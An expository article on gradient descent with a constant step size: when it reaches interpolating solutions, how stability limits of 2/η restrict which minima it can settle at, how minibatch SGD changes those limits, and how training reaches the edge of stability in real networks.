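# Does gradient descent with a constant step size reach interpolating solutions? How step size and sample count shape what a network learns

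## What is interpolation, and when is gradient descent known to reach it?

Gradient descent (GD) is a method for fitting a model's parameters to data. It starts from some setting of the parameters, computes the direction in which the error on the training data falls fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so infinitely many settings may fit the examples exactly. GD ends at no more than one of these settings, and which one it reaches, if any, may depend partly on the step size.

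Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's prediction on input $x$, where $\theta$ is the list of all parameters, and let the training set hold $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and a numerical label. The squared training loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 ,$$

and GD updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, and the fixed number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a continuous path called the gradient flow, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$, which is easier to analyse.

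An interpolating solution is a setting of the parameters with $f_\theta(x_i)=y_i$ for every $i$, so that $L(\theta)=0$. A model is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit any labels exactly, usually in infinitely many ways. Since the loss cannot be negative, every interpolating solution is a global minimum. A local minimum only needs a loss no higher than that of nearby points, so its loss may be well above zero.

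Two minima with the same loss can differ in shape. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, describes how the loss curves around a point. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the largest curvature in any direction. A minimum with low sharpness is called flat.

Real labels usually contain error. The standard model is $y_i=f_0(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_0$ is the true function and the label noise $\varepsilon_i$ is random with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. An interpolating solution fits these labels exactly, including the noise.

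Interpolating solutions all have zero loss, so the loss can't distinguish between them. If training still tends to reach some rather than others, the tendency comes from the algorithm and is usually called implicit bias. Sutherland's (2023) lecture notes, *Implicit Regularization*, describe it as the algorithm selecting among equally valid solutions without an explicit rule for doing so.

### Linear regression

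For a linear model the whole story fits on a page. Let $f_w(x)=w\cdot x$ with $d$ weights and $n<d$ examples, and stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$. Then $L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\|Xw-y\|^2$, the gradient is $\frac1n X^\top(Xw-y)$, and the Hessian is $H=\frac1n X^\top X$. If no input is a combination of the others, exact solutions exist for any labels. Pick one and call it $w^*$. Subtracting it from both sides of the update gives

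$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(I-\eta H)(w_t-w^*).$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step therefore multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. That distance shrinks if $0<\eta\lambda<2$ and grows if $\eta\lambda>2$. GD converges from every starting point exactly when

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)} .$$

Directions with $\lambda=0$ are at right angles to every training input, so gradient steps never change the weights along them. Sutherland shows that when GD converges, its limit is the component of $w_0$ in those directions plus $X^\dagger y$, the exact solution with the smallest norm ($X^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$). This limit does not depend on $\eta$, so GD started from $w_0=0$ reaches the minimum-norm interpolating solution for any step size at which it converges.

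The smallest case is one equation in two unknowns. Take a single example with input $(1,2)$ and label 5, so that every point on the line $w_1+2w_2=5$ interpolates. The Hessian has eigenvalues 5 and 0, which puts the limit at $\eta=2/5$, and each step multiplies the prediction error by $1-5\eta$. Starting from $(0,0)$:

| η | Factor 1 − 5η | First iterates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5), (0.875, 1.75) | approaches (1, 2) from one side |
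| 0.2 | 0 | (1, 2) | arrives in one step |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | (1.5, 3), (0.75, 1.5), (1.125, 2.25) | approaches (1, 2), overshooting each time |
| 0.4 | −1 | (2, 4), (0, 0), (2, 4) | jumps back and forth forever |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | (2.5, 5), (−1.25, −2.5), (4.375, 8.75) | diverges |

Every run that converges ends at $(1,2)$, the point on the line closest to the origin. The endpoint does depend on the starting point. From $(2,-1)$, GD ends at $(3,1)$, again for every $\eta$ below 0.4. With more examples, the step size also determines how quickly the slowest direction converges, and even with a well-chosen $\eta$, GD needs more steps as the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue grows.

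Increasing the sample size does little to lower the step-size limit here. The limit is $2n/\sigma_{\max}(X)^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}(X)$ is the largest singular value of $X$. Sutherland shows that a limit of this kind stays above a positive constant for standard Gaussian inputs whose dimension $d$ grows in proportion to $n$. If $d$ is fixed instead, $n$ eventually exceeds it, and a linear model then generally cannot fit the data exactly.

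The step size cannot separate the interpolating solutions, because the Hessian $\frac1n X^\top X$ does not depend on $w$. They all have the same sharpness, so a step that is short enough for one is short enough for all. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this observation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* and turned to the norm to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The norm helped only partly. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm exact fit had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6%, even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

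### Networks can fit random labels

The same paper is better known for an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, and it scored 85.75% on the test set. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without retuning.

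It is easy to prove that networks can interpolate. Zhang and colleagues built a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights that can match any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(z,0)$. The network projects the inputs onto a line along which no two coincide, and one neuron switches on just before each point. The leftmost point then depends on one neuron, the next on two, and so on, so the output weights can be chosen one at a time, from left to right, to match each label.

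The experiment was strong evidence against the idea that networks generalise because they are too simple to memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from this experiment, and from the observation that the learning algorithm generalises despite having no simple model class. The experiment is weaker evidence about GD with a constant step size, because Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks by SGD with momentum and cut the step size by 5% after every pass through the data. Also, 100% accuracy only requires the right class to get the highest score on every image, which is a weaker condition than matching a numerical label exactly.

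### Proofs for very wide networks

Two papers from 2018 supplied what the experiment lacked, an argument that training reaches zero squared loss. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, did it for GD with a constant positive step size. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\max(w_r\cdot x,0).$$

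The output weights $a_r$ are fixed random signs, and GD trains only the $w_r$, which start as independent standard Gaussian vectors. The inputs have length 1, no two are parallel, and the labels are bounded.

The proof follows the $n$ predictions instead of the weights. Collect them in a vector $u$. Under gradient flow on the summed loss,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u),$$

where the entry $H_{ij}(t)$ measures how much a weight change that corrects example $j$ also moves the prediction on example $i$. (This $H$ is an $n\times n$ matrix over examples, and is not the Hessian.) If its smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive number, the error $y-u$ decays exponentially. At the start, in a wide network, $H$ is close to a fixed matrix $H^\infty$ whose smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. The remaining worry is that $H$ might drift. It changes only when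 neurons switch on or off for some example, which requires the weights to move, and fast decay of the error keeps them from moving far: each $w_r$ travels a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ at most. Wide enough, and the two facts hold each other up for the whole of training. The discrete version adds a bound on the error that a finite step introduces.

"Wide enough" means $m$ of order at least $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 examples, the factor $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$. The step size must be of order $\lambda_0/n^2$ or smaller for the summed loss that Du and colleagues use, or $\lambda_0/n$ for the average loss $L$ defined above. Since $\lambda_0$ is at most ½ in their setting, the theorem covers only shorter steps as the dataset grows. In a fixed dimension, the permitted step size shrinks further because more samples means closer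 neighbours, and two nearly parallel inputs push $\lambda_0$ towards zero. These conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so longer steps may also work.

Du and colleagues also ran gradient descent with a fixed step size on pure noise, using 1,000 random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions with random Gaussian labels. Wider networks converged faster and their weights moved less, as the theory predicts. However, interpolation is relatively easy in this setting because there are as many dimensions as samples.

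*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gives a companion result for fully connected networks of any depth, in the limit where the width of every hidden layer goes to infinity. The weights again start as independent Gaussians, and each layer's output is scaled down by the square root of the preceding layer's width. The neural tangent kernel generalizes the matrix $H$ above. For any two inputs, it gives how strongly a training step on one changes the prediction on the other. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is the same on every run and stays constant over any bounded training time. The network's predictions then follow a linear differential equation, which leads to an exact fit if the kernel is positive definite. Jacot and colleagues prove that it is for inputs on a sphere and non-polynomial activation functions. The theorem about training assumes a smooth activation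 function, which formally excludes the ReLU, and it concerns gradient flow, so it gives no value for $\eta$.

Later work reduced the required width. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) called the first conditions unrealistic and relaxed them. In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) needed a width that grows only with powers of logarithms, but their result is for classification, where the goal is to get the class right.

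### Weights that barely move

All of these regression proofs rely on the weights staying close to where they started. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this lazy training and argued that it comes from the scale of the model's output rather than from width itself. For almost any smooth model whose output starts at zero, multiplying the output by a large number $\alpha$ means that the weights need to move only a distance of order $1/\alpha$ to change the predictions by a given amount. Over so short a distance, the model is nearly a linear function of its weights. Making a network very wide, with the usual initialisation, has the same effect.

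The theorems prove that GD interpolates by reducing the problem to linear regression, with the network's derivatives at initialisation as the inputs. As in ordinary linear regression, GD in the lazy limit goes to the interpolating solution nearest its starting point, and $\eta$ sets how fast it gets there.

Feature learning is the opposite regime. The weights move far, neurons turn towards directions that matter for the task, and the linear approximation stops being accurate. Chizat and colleagues compared the two regimes on CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11, a convolutional network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearised; a widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. These comparisons are not between two exact fits, because the linearised networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their *training* images correctly. Their equations were badly conditioned, which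 makes convergence very slow. In a smaller, cleaner experiment, Chizat and colleagues generated labels from a network of three neurons and trained a larger two-layer network to match them. In a two-dimensional example, training loss came close to zero with both small and large initial weights, but only the network with small initial weights recovered the three underlying neurons. With 100-dimensional inputs, test error rose as the initial weights grew and training became lazier.

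Chizat and colleagues agree that extremely wide networks become lazy, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. If they are right, the convergence proofs cover a regime that practitioners have reason to avoid.

### When an exact fit does harm

Whether GD should interpolate depends on the noise. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by how their expected test error behaves as $n$ grows to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to the lowest value any predictor could achieve, tempered if it tends to a higher finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without bound in regression or approaches that of random guessing in classification. Overfitting is catastrophic, for example, when a polynomial has just high enough degree to pass through all $n$ noisy points.

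Joining neighbouring points with straight lines is tempered. At a fraction $s$ of the way between two neighbours, the line averages their noise with weights $1-s$ and $s$, so the error variance is $\sigma^2\big((1-s)^2+s^2\big)$. Averaged over $s$, this is $\tfrac23\sigma^2$. Adding points shortens the segments but does not change this average, so more data does not reduce the error from noise.

Interpolation does worse at the training inputs, where any interpolating solution is off by exactly $\varepsilon_i$ at $x_i$ and so has a mean squared error of about $\sigma^2$ for every $n$. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore state in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that no interpolating solution is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as data accumulate, in fixed-design regression, which measures error at the training inputs. The one way an interpolating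 solution can be consistent on fresh inputs is to follow the true function nearly everywhere and jump to each noisy label in a spike so narrow that test points almost never land in it.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) measures smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function's derivatives up to some order. It proves that, in a fixed dimension, if a function interpolates noisy data and its norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, its excess test error stays above a positive constant however large the sample size $n$ becomes. Among $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the typical gap is of order $n^{-1/d}$, and a function this smooth has to stay wrong over a ball of about that radius around a badly mislabelled point. Each ball takes up a share of space of order $1/n$, and a fixed proportion of the points are badly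 mislabelled, so together the balls cover a fixed proportion of the space. The theorem holds for a limited range of smoothness orders, and it applies to a trained network only if training returns a function of nearly minimal norm.

There are exceptions, but they look contrived. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) surveys several results in which minimum-norm interpolation with standard kernels does badly in fixed dimension, and one in which adding spikes to the kernel by hand fixes this. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies a predictor that takes a weighted average of the labels, with weights proportional to distance to the power $-\beta$. Overfitting is benign when $\beta$ equals the dimension, tempered when $\beta$ is larger, and catastrophic when it is smaller.

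High dimension is the more natural setting for benign overfitting. Most theorems on it, as Mallinar and colleagues point out, assume that the dimension $d$ exceeds the number of samples or grows with it. For the kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks, they find tempered overfitting, with an excess error that falls in proportion to $1/d$. That calculation rests on an approximate formula from statistical physics, but their experiments on finite networks agree with it. They flipped a share of the labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNets until the networks interpolated. Test error levelled off above zero as the training set grew. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) later proved the same kind of behaviour for the smallest interpolating network and for a randomly chosen interpolating network, but neither result involves GD.

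In another experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a ReLU network to learn a constant function from labels with Gaussian noise. Training and test error fell together at first, until the test error was close to the best possible. Then the training error dropped below the noise level, which no predictor can do without fitting noise, and the test error rose from there until the end of training. A method that stopped on its own when the test error began to rise would have a lower test error than one that interpolates.

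### The question for nonlinear networks

In linear regression and in the lazy limit, the step size cannot cause such a halt, because the curvature is the same at every interpolating solution. Multiplying two parameters together is enough to make the curvature differ between solutions. Let $f(x)=abx$, with parameters $a$ and $b$ and a single example $x=1$, $y=1$. Every pair with $ab=1$ interpolates, and the sharpness there is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and just over 16 at $(4,\tfrac14)$. A step size that lets GD settle at $(1,1)$ may be much too large for it to settle at $(4,\tfrac14)$. The sample count also matters, because an exact fit has to reproduce the error in every noisy label. Does the solution GD reaches in a nonlinear network then depend on $\eta$ and $n$, and can the two together prevent it from reaching any interpolating solution?

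## At which minima can gradient descent with a fixed step size settle?

GD can settle at a minimum only if the loss there is not too sharply curved for the step size. In linear regression, the loss is a parabola along each eigenvector of the Hessian. As the previous section showed, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along that eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the distance does not grow if the curvature $\lambda$ is at most $2/\eta$. If $\lambda$ is larger, each step overshoots so far that GD lands further from the minimum.

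Most losses look like a parabola only near a minimum. Close to a minimum $\theta^*$ with Hessian $H$, the gradient is approximately $H(\theta-\theta^*)$, and putting this into the GD update gives

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\approx(I-\eta H)(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

*How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) introduced linear stability, a property of this simplified update. In the version that Qiao and colleagues use for GD, a minimum is linearly stable if runs of the simplified update that start within $\epsilon$ of it end up no further than $\epsilon$ away. They prove that this holds exactly when the sharpness $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is at most $2/\eta$.

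The proof applies the argument from linear regression to $H$. No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so if the largest is at most $2/\eta$, the distance from the minimum cannot grow in any direction. If the largest exceeds $2/\eta$, a run that starts away from the minimum along the corresponding eigenvector leaves any ball around the minimum, however flat the other directions are. *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) gives the example $20\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, whose curvatures are 40 and 2. GD converges on it with $\eta=2/41$ and diverges with $\eta=2/39$.

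The condition does not depend on the value of the loss, so it applies equally to interpolating solutions and to local minima that leave some error. It requires second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks where a neuron switches on exactly at a training input, so the lemma does not cover minima at such points.

### The minima of a two-parameter model

The model at the end of the previous section, with its parameters renamed, has the loss $L(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ and the Hessian

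$$\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 2uv-1\\ 2uv-1 & u^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the curve of minima $uv=1$, the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the determinant is $u^2v^2-1=0$. One eigenvalue is therefore 0, in the direction along the curve, and the other equals the trace, $u^2+v^2$. This is the sharpness. It can be written as $(u-v)^2+2$, so it is smallest at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, where it is 2, and it grows without limit towards the ends of the curve. The stable minima are those with $u^2+v^2\le 2/\eta$:

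| η | Limit 2/η | Stable minima with u > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | u from 0.22 to 4.47 |
| 0.25 | 8 | u from 0.36 to 2.81 |
| 0.5 | 4 | u from 0.52 to 1.93 |
| 1 | 2 | only u = 1, a borderline case |
| 1.1 | 1.82 | none |

All of these minima represent the same function, $f(x)=x$. In this model, the step size restricts which parameters GD can settle on but does not affect the predictions unless it rules out every minimum.

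### Landing on an unstable minimum

GD stays at an unstable minimum if it lands on one exactly, because the gradient there is zero. For example, with $\eta=0.5$, GD starting from $(2,-1)$, where the gradient is $(3,-6)$, reaches $(0.5,2)$ in one step. This point is a minimum with sharpness 4.25, just over the limit of 4. A run from $(1.99,-1)$ narrowly misses the curve of minima. Its prediction error then changes sign at every step and grows by several per cent each time, until the run moves towards a flatter part of the curve.

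Suppose that every stationary point in a region (a point with zero gradient) either has a direction of negative curvature or has sharpness above $2/\eta$. Ahn and colleagues prove that GD then converges to one of these points only from a set of starting points with zero volume. A random Gaussian initialisation falls in this set with probability zero.

Their proof starts with the behavior of GD close to such a point. The GD update stretches at least one direction there, and by the stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, only runs on a lower-dimensional surface can stay close forever. That surface has zero volume. Any run that converges to the point must reach the surface after some number of steps $t$, so its start belongs to the set of points that $t$ steps take to the surface. If this set has zero volume for each $t$, so does the union over all $t$.

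That last condition can fail, because a GD step can collapse a large set onto one point. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which the loss is $\theta^2$ when $|\theta|>2$ and $\tfrac12\theta^4-3\theta^2+8$ otherwise. With $\eta=0.5$, a single step from anywhere with $|\theta|>2$ leads to exactly 0, which is a local maximum, and GD stays there. With $\eta=0.25$ this does not happen. Ahn and colleagues assumed that the update has no such collapses. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved it for networks built from fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, with ReLU and most other common activation functions, at almost every step size. Their proof works for any number of examples, so it also covers minibatches. The question remains open for recurrent networks.

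Interpolating solutions need one more adjustment, because in an overparameterised network they are not isolated. With $D$ parameters and $n$ examples, they generally form a smooth surface of dimension $D-n$. The curvature along the surface is zero and the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is 1, so GD has no tendency to return to the same point after a small push along it. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, therefore consider only the $n$ directions at right angles to the surface. Write $\phi_i$ for the gradient of the prediction on example $i$ with respect to the parameters. At an interpolating solution the Hessian is

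$$H=\frac{\phi_1\phi_1^\top+\dots+\phi_n\phi_n^\top}{n} ,$$

and the right-angled, or normal, directions are the combinations of the gradients $\phi_i$. Chemnitz and Engel define $\mu(\theta^*)$ as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the linearised step stretches or shrinks any normal direction. Under mild assumptions, they prove that the sign of $\mu$ determines whether GD can get there. If $\mu$ is negative, a randomly started run has a positive chance of converging to some solution in any neighbourhood of $\theta^*$ on the surface, however small. If $\mu$ is positive, there is a neighbourhood for which that chance is zero. A negative $\mu$ means that every curvature in the normal directions is below $2/\eta$, so the rule from the parabola survives as a theorem about which exact fits GD can reach.

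Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* that the rule limits the step size when there is a single minimum, but limits which minima GD can find when there is a whole surface of them. The exception is when all the minima have nearly the same sharpness, as in the lazy regime.

### Step sizes with no convergence at all

GD cannot settle at any minimum if all of them are too sharp. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) proves that this happens at large enough step sizes in linear networks trained with the squared loss. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function in between. Each non-zero curvature grows without limit as one moves outwards along the set of minima, so it has a smallest value somewhere on that set.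 Once $2/\eta$ is below these smallest values, every minimum is unstable, and GD converges to a minimum only from a set of starting points with zero volume. The two-parameter model is the simplest case, and its threshold is $\eta=1$.

The argument also applies to a non-linear network if all of its minima are sharper than $2/\eta$, but whether they are depends on the network and the data. If every exact fit is too sharp but some other local minimum is flat enough, GD cannot settle at an interpolating solution but may still converge to that other minimum, with a positive training loss.

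Even when stable minima exist, GD may not find them from a given start. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, worked out exactly when it does for the loss $\tfrac12(u\cdot v-y)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ may be vectors. Let $s=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$ at the starting point. For almost every start, GD converges to an exact fit if $\eta$ is below

$$\eta^*=\min\left\{\frac{1}{|y|},\ \frac{8}{s+\sqrt{s^2-16\,y\,(u\cdot v-y)}}\right\}$$

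and converges to no minimum if $\eta$ is above it. The first term is the step size beyond which no minimum is stable. The second depends on the start and becomes small when the initial weights are large.

If $y=1$ and the two-parameter model starts at $(5,5)$, then $s=50$, the square root is 46, and $\eta^*=8/96=1/12$. At this step size, GD alternates between $(5,5)$ and $(-5,-5)$ forever. With $\eta=0.5$, the first step leads to $(-55,-55)$ and the run diverges, although the curve has a long stretch of stable minima at that step size.

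The formula also applies to a run that starts next to a sharp minimum. At a minimum the square root equals $s$, which is also the sharpness, so the second term becomes $4/s$, twice the stability limit $2/s$. At $(4,\tfrac14)$ the sharpness is about 16.06, which puts the stability limit at about 0.125 and the second term at about 0.249. A run from nearby settles close to where it started if $\eta$ is below 0.125. Between 0.125 and 0.249 it almost always leaves and converges to a flatter exact fit, and above 0.249 it almost never converges. So when a step size makes one interpolating solution unstable, gradient descent may still converge to another.

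### Cycles and fractal boundaries

GD can fail to converge without diverging. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) studies one-dimensional losses $l$ that satisfy $3(l''')^2>l''\,l''''$ at a minimum with $l''>0$. If $\eta$ is slightly above the limit $2/l''$, GD started near the minimum ends up alternating between two points, one on each side of it. The function $\log\cosh z$ satisfies the condition at its minimum $z=0$, where $l''=1$. With $\eta=2.1$, GD ends up alternating between about 0.39 and $-0.39$. The curvature decreases away from the minimum, which stops the overshoot from growing. A parabola has constant curvature, and it fails the condition because both sides are zero.

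Activation functions may have a similar effect in networks. Ahn and colleagues trained three networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the cross-entropy loss and $\eta=2/30$. The network without activation functions diverged. The losses of the tanh and ReLU networks fluctuated but fell in the long run. Ahn and colleagues propose that the activation functions prevent divergence by creating a bounded region around the minima that GD steps cannot leave.

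Linear stability does not apply to a run that does not converge. Qiao and colleagues therefore also consider runs whose sharpness, from some step onwards, stays below $2e^{\epsilon}/\eta$ for a small $\epsilon$. They base this assumption on experiments with real networks and do not derive it from the update rule.

Near the largest step size that works, the outcome can become unpredictable. In the model of Liang and Montúfar, the starting points that converge at a given step size fill a bounded region with a smooth edge, apart from a set of zero volume. For any range of sharpness between the lowest possible value and $2/\eta$, every ball around a point on the edge contains a positive volume of starting points that lead to minima in that range. Knowing the starting point more precisely therefore does not help predict where a run from the edge will end, except that the endpoint will almost surely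 be stable. Liang and Montúfar also prove that the model has cycles of every length.

With a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)$ on the size of the weights, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that do not becomes a fractal. After Liang and Montúfar remove the symmetries of the problem, this boundary consists of three smaller copies of itself. They estimate its dimension at 1.249, whereas a smooth curve has dimension 1. Very close to the boundary, it is practically impossible to tell whether a run will converge. The minima of the penalised loss do not fit the data exactly, however, because a small penalty leaves the prediction short of the label by $\gamma$. The unpredictability also disappears with smaller steps. At less than half the step size for which Liang and Montúfar guarantee convergence, GD converges to the nearest minimum from almost every starting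 point.

Liang and Montúfar found similar behaviour in a three-layer ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. At large step sizes, small changes in $\eta$ scattered the final sharpness over almost the whole range below $2/\eta$. They tested only one small network, and their proofs do not cover it.

### Minibatches

SGD can settle at an interpolating solution because each example's gradient is zero there, so no batch moves the parameters. At other minima, only the average gradient has to be zero. The gradients of individual examples are generally nonzero, so SGD with a constant step size keeps moving.

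Whether an interpolating solution is stable under SGD depends on how much the curvature varies between examples. Suppose there is one parameter, and the loss on example $i$ has curvature $a_i$, with mean $a$ and variance $s^2$ over the $n$ examples. For a random batch of $B$ different examples, the average curvature has mean $a$ and variance $s^2\frac{n-B}{B(n-1)}$. One step therefore multiplies the expected squared distance to the solution by

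$$(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2 s^2\,\frac{n-B}{B(n-1)} .$$

Wu, Ma and E count a minimum as stable for SGD if the expected squared distance from it stays bounded, which here requires this factor to be at most 1. The second term is never negative, so this condition is at least as strict as $a\le 2/\eta$, and the two conditions are the same when the batch is the whole dataset. In their experiments, when they started SGD from a minimum that GD had found, it usually moved to a different one.

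With many parameters, the matrix version of this factor gives a sufficient condition for mean square stability. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition at interpolating minima. It also proves that reducing the batch size never raises the largest stable step size.

An average can be misleading, though, because a few runs with enormous errors may dominate it. Chemnitz and Engel use the long-run growth rate of a typical run instead, known as the Lyapunov exponent:

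$$\lambda(\theta^*)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\log\big\|A_t\cdots A_2A_1\big\| ,$$

where $A_k$ is the linearised update for the example that SGD draws at step $k$, restricted to the normal directions. Almost every sequence of examples gives the same limit. With batches of one example and a technical condition on the minimum, they prove that SGD can reach the neighbourhood of $\theta^*$ if the exponent is negative and cannot if it is positive. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) had arrived at the same criterion for stability in probability. It is strictly weaker than the criterion of Wu, Ma and E.

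The difference appears even with one parameter and two examples, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 6. If SGD draws one example at a time, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta$ or $1-6\eta$ with equal probability. The typical error shrinks when the product of the two factors lies between $-1$ and 1.

| Method and criterion | Stable step sizes |
|---|---|
| GD | η up to 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
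| SGD, mean squared error stays bounded | η up to 14/37 ≈ 0.38 |
| SGD, almost every run converges | η below 1/2, and again between 2/3 and 7/6 |

At $\eta=1$, GD multiplies the error by $-2.5$ at every step and diverges. SGD multiplies it by $-5$ whenever it draws the second example, but once it draws the first, the error drops to zero and stays there.

The stability condition for SGD is reliably stricter than the one for GD only when stability is defined in the mean-square sense. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar instead used the Lyapunov exponent to compute the stable minima of a ReLU network with two parameters. In one setting, with $\eta=0.15$, the minima stable for SGD were a subset of those stable for GD. In another, with $\eta=0.3$ and different data, the two sets did not overlap. Whether any general relation connects them is an open problem.

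## What happens to curvature when real networks are trained with a fixed step size?

The stability limit $2/\eta$ matters in practice because training doesn't normally end at much flatter minima. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness throughout full-batch GD and found that it tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then stay there.

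Their main example is a fully connected tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss. At $\eta=2/600$ the limit is 600, and the sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose for the rest of training without reaching the limit. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. At $\eta=0.01$ the limit is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, a little further each time, as they would on a parabola that is too steep. For about 200 steps the jumps were too small to affect the loss, and then the loss spiked.

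On a parabola the run would have diverged, but here the loss came back down and kept falling overall, with many small rises on the way. During this phase, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above it.

The quadratic model predicts when GD becomes unstable but not what happens next. Cohen and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss, partway through training, with its quadratic approximation at the current weights. Before the edge, GD behaved almost the same on both. At the edge, it quickly diverged on the approximation but kept making progress on the real loss. In another test, they cut the step size from $2/200$ to $2/300$ while GD was at the edge. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only when GD was back at the edge, so the larger step size had been holding it down.

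Cohen and colleagues reproduced this pattern on eleven fully connected and convolutional architectures with two loss functions, on deep linear networks, on a one-dimensional regression task and on a small transformer trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. The pattern also held with momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one. In its standard form, momentum changes the limit for a parabola to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, and the sharpness rose to this new limit.

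When a VGG convolutional network was trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with a close approximation of gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the edge of stability, GD would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training with $\eta=0.16$ took 329 steps, so any practical step size leads to the edge for a network like this one.

These runs stopped at 99% training accuracy, so they don't establish that GD at the edge drives the squared loss to zero. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe how runs that do converge tend to finish with sharpness slightly below $2/\eta$, and they built a simple function on which they could prove this.

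### Measurements since 2025

Newer measurements extend the pattern to other models. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, trained a two-layer transformer on 100 film-review sentences with $\eta=2/400$. Its sharpness rose to 400 and then oscillated around that value with decreasing amplitude. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, found progressive sharpening in linear recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They reached the edge at large step sizes but not at small ones.

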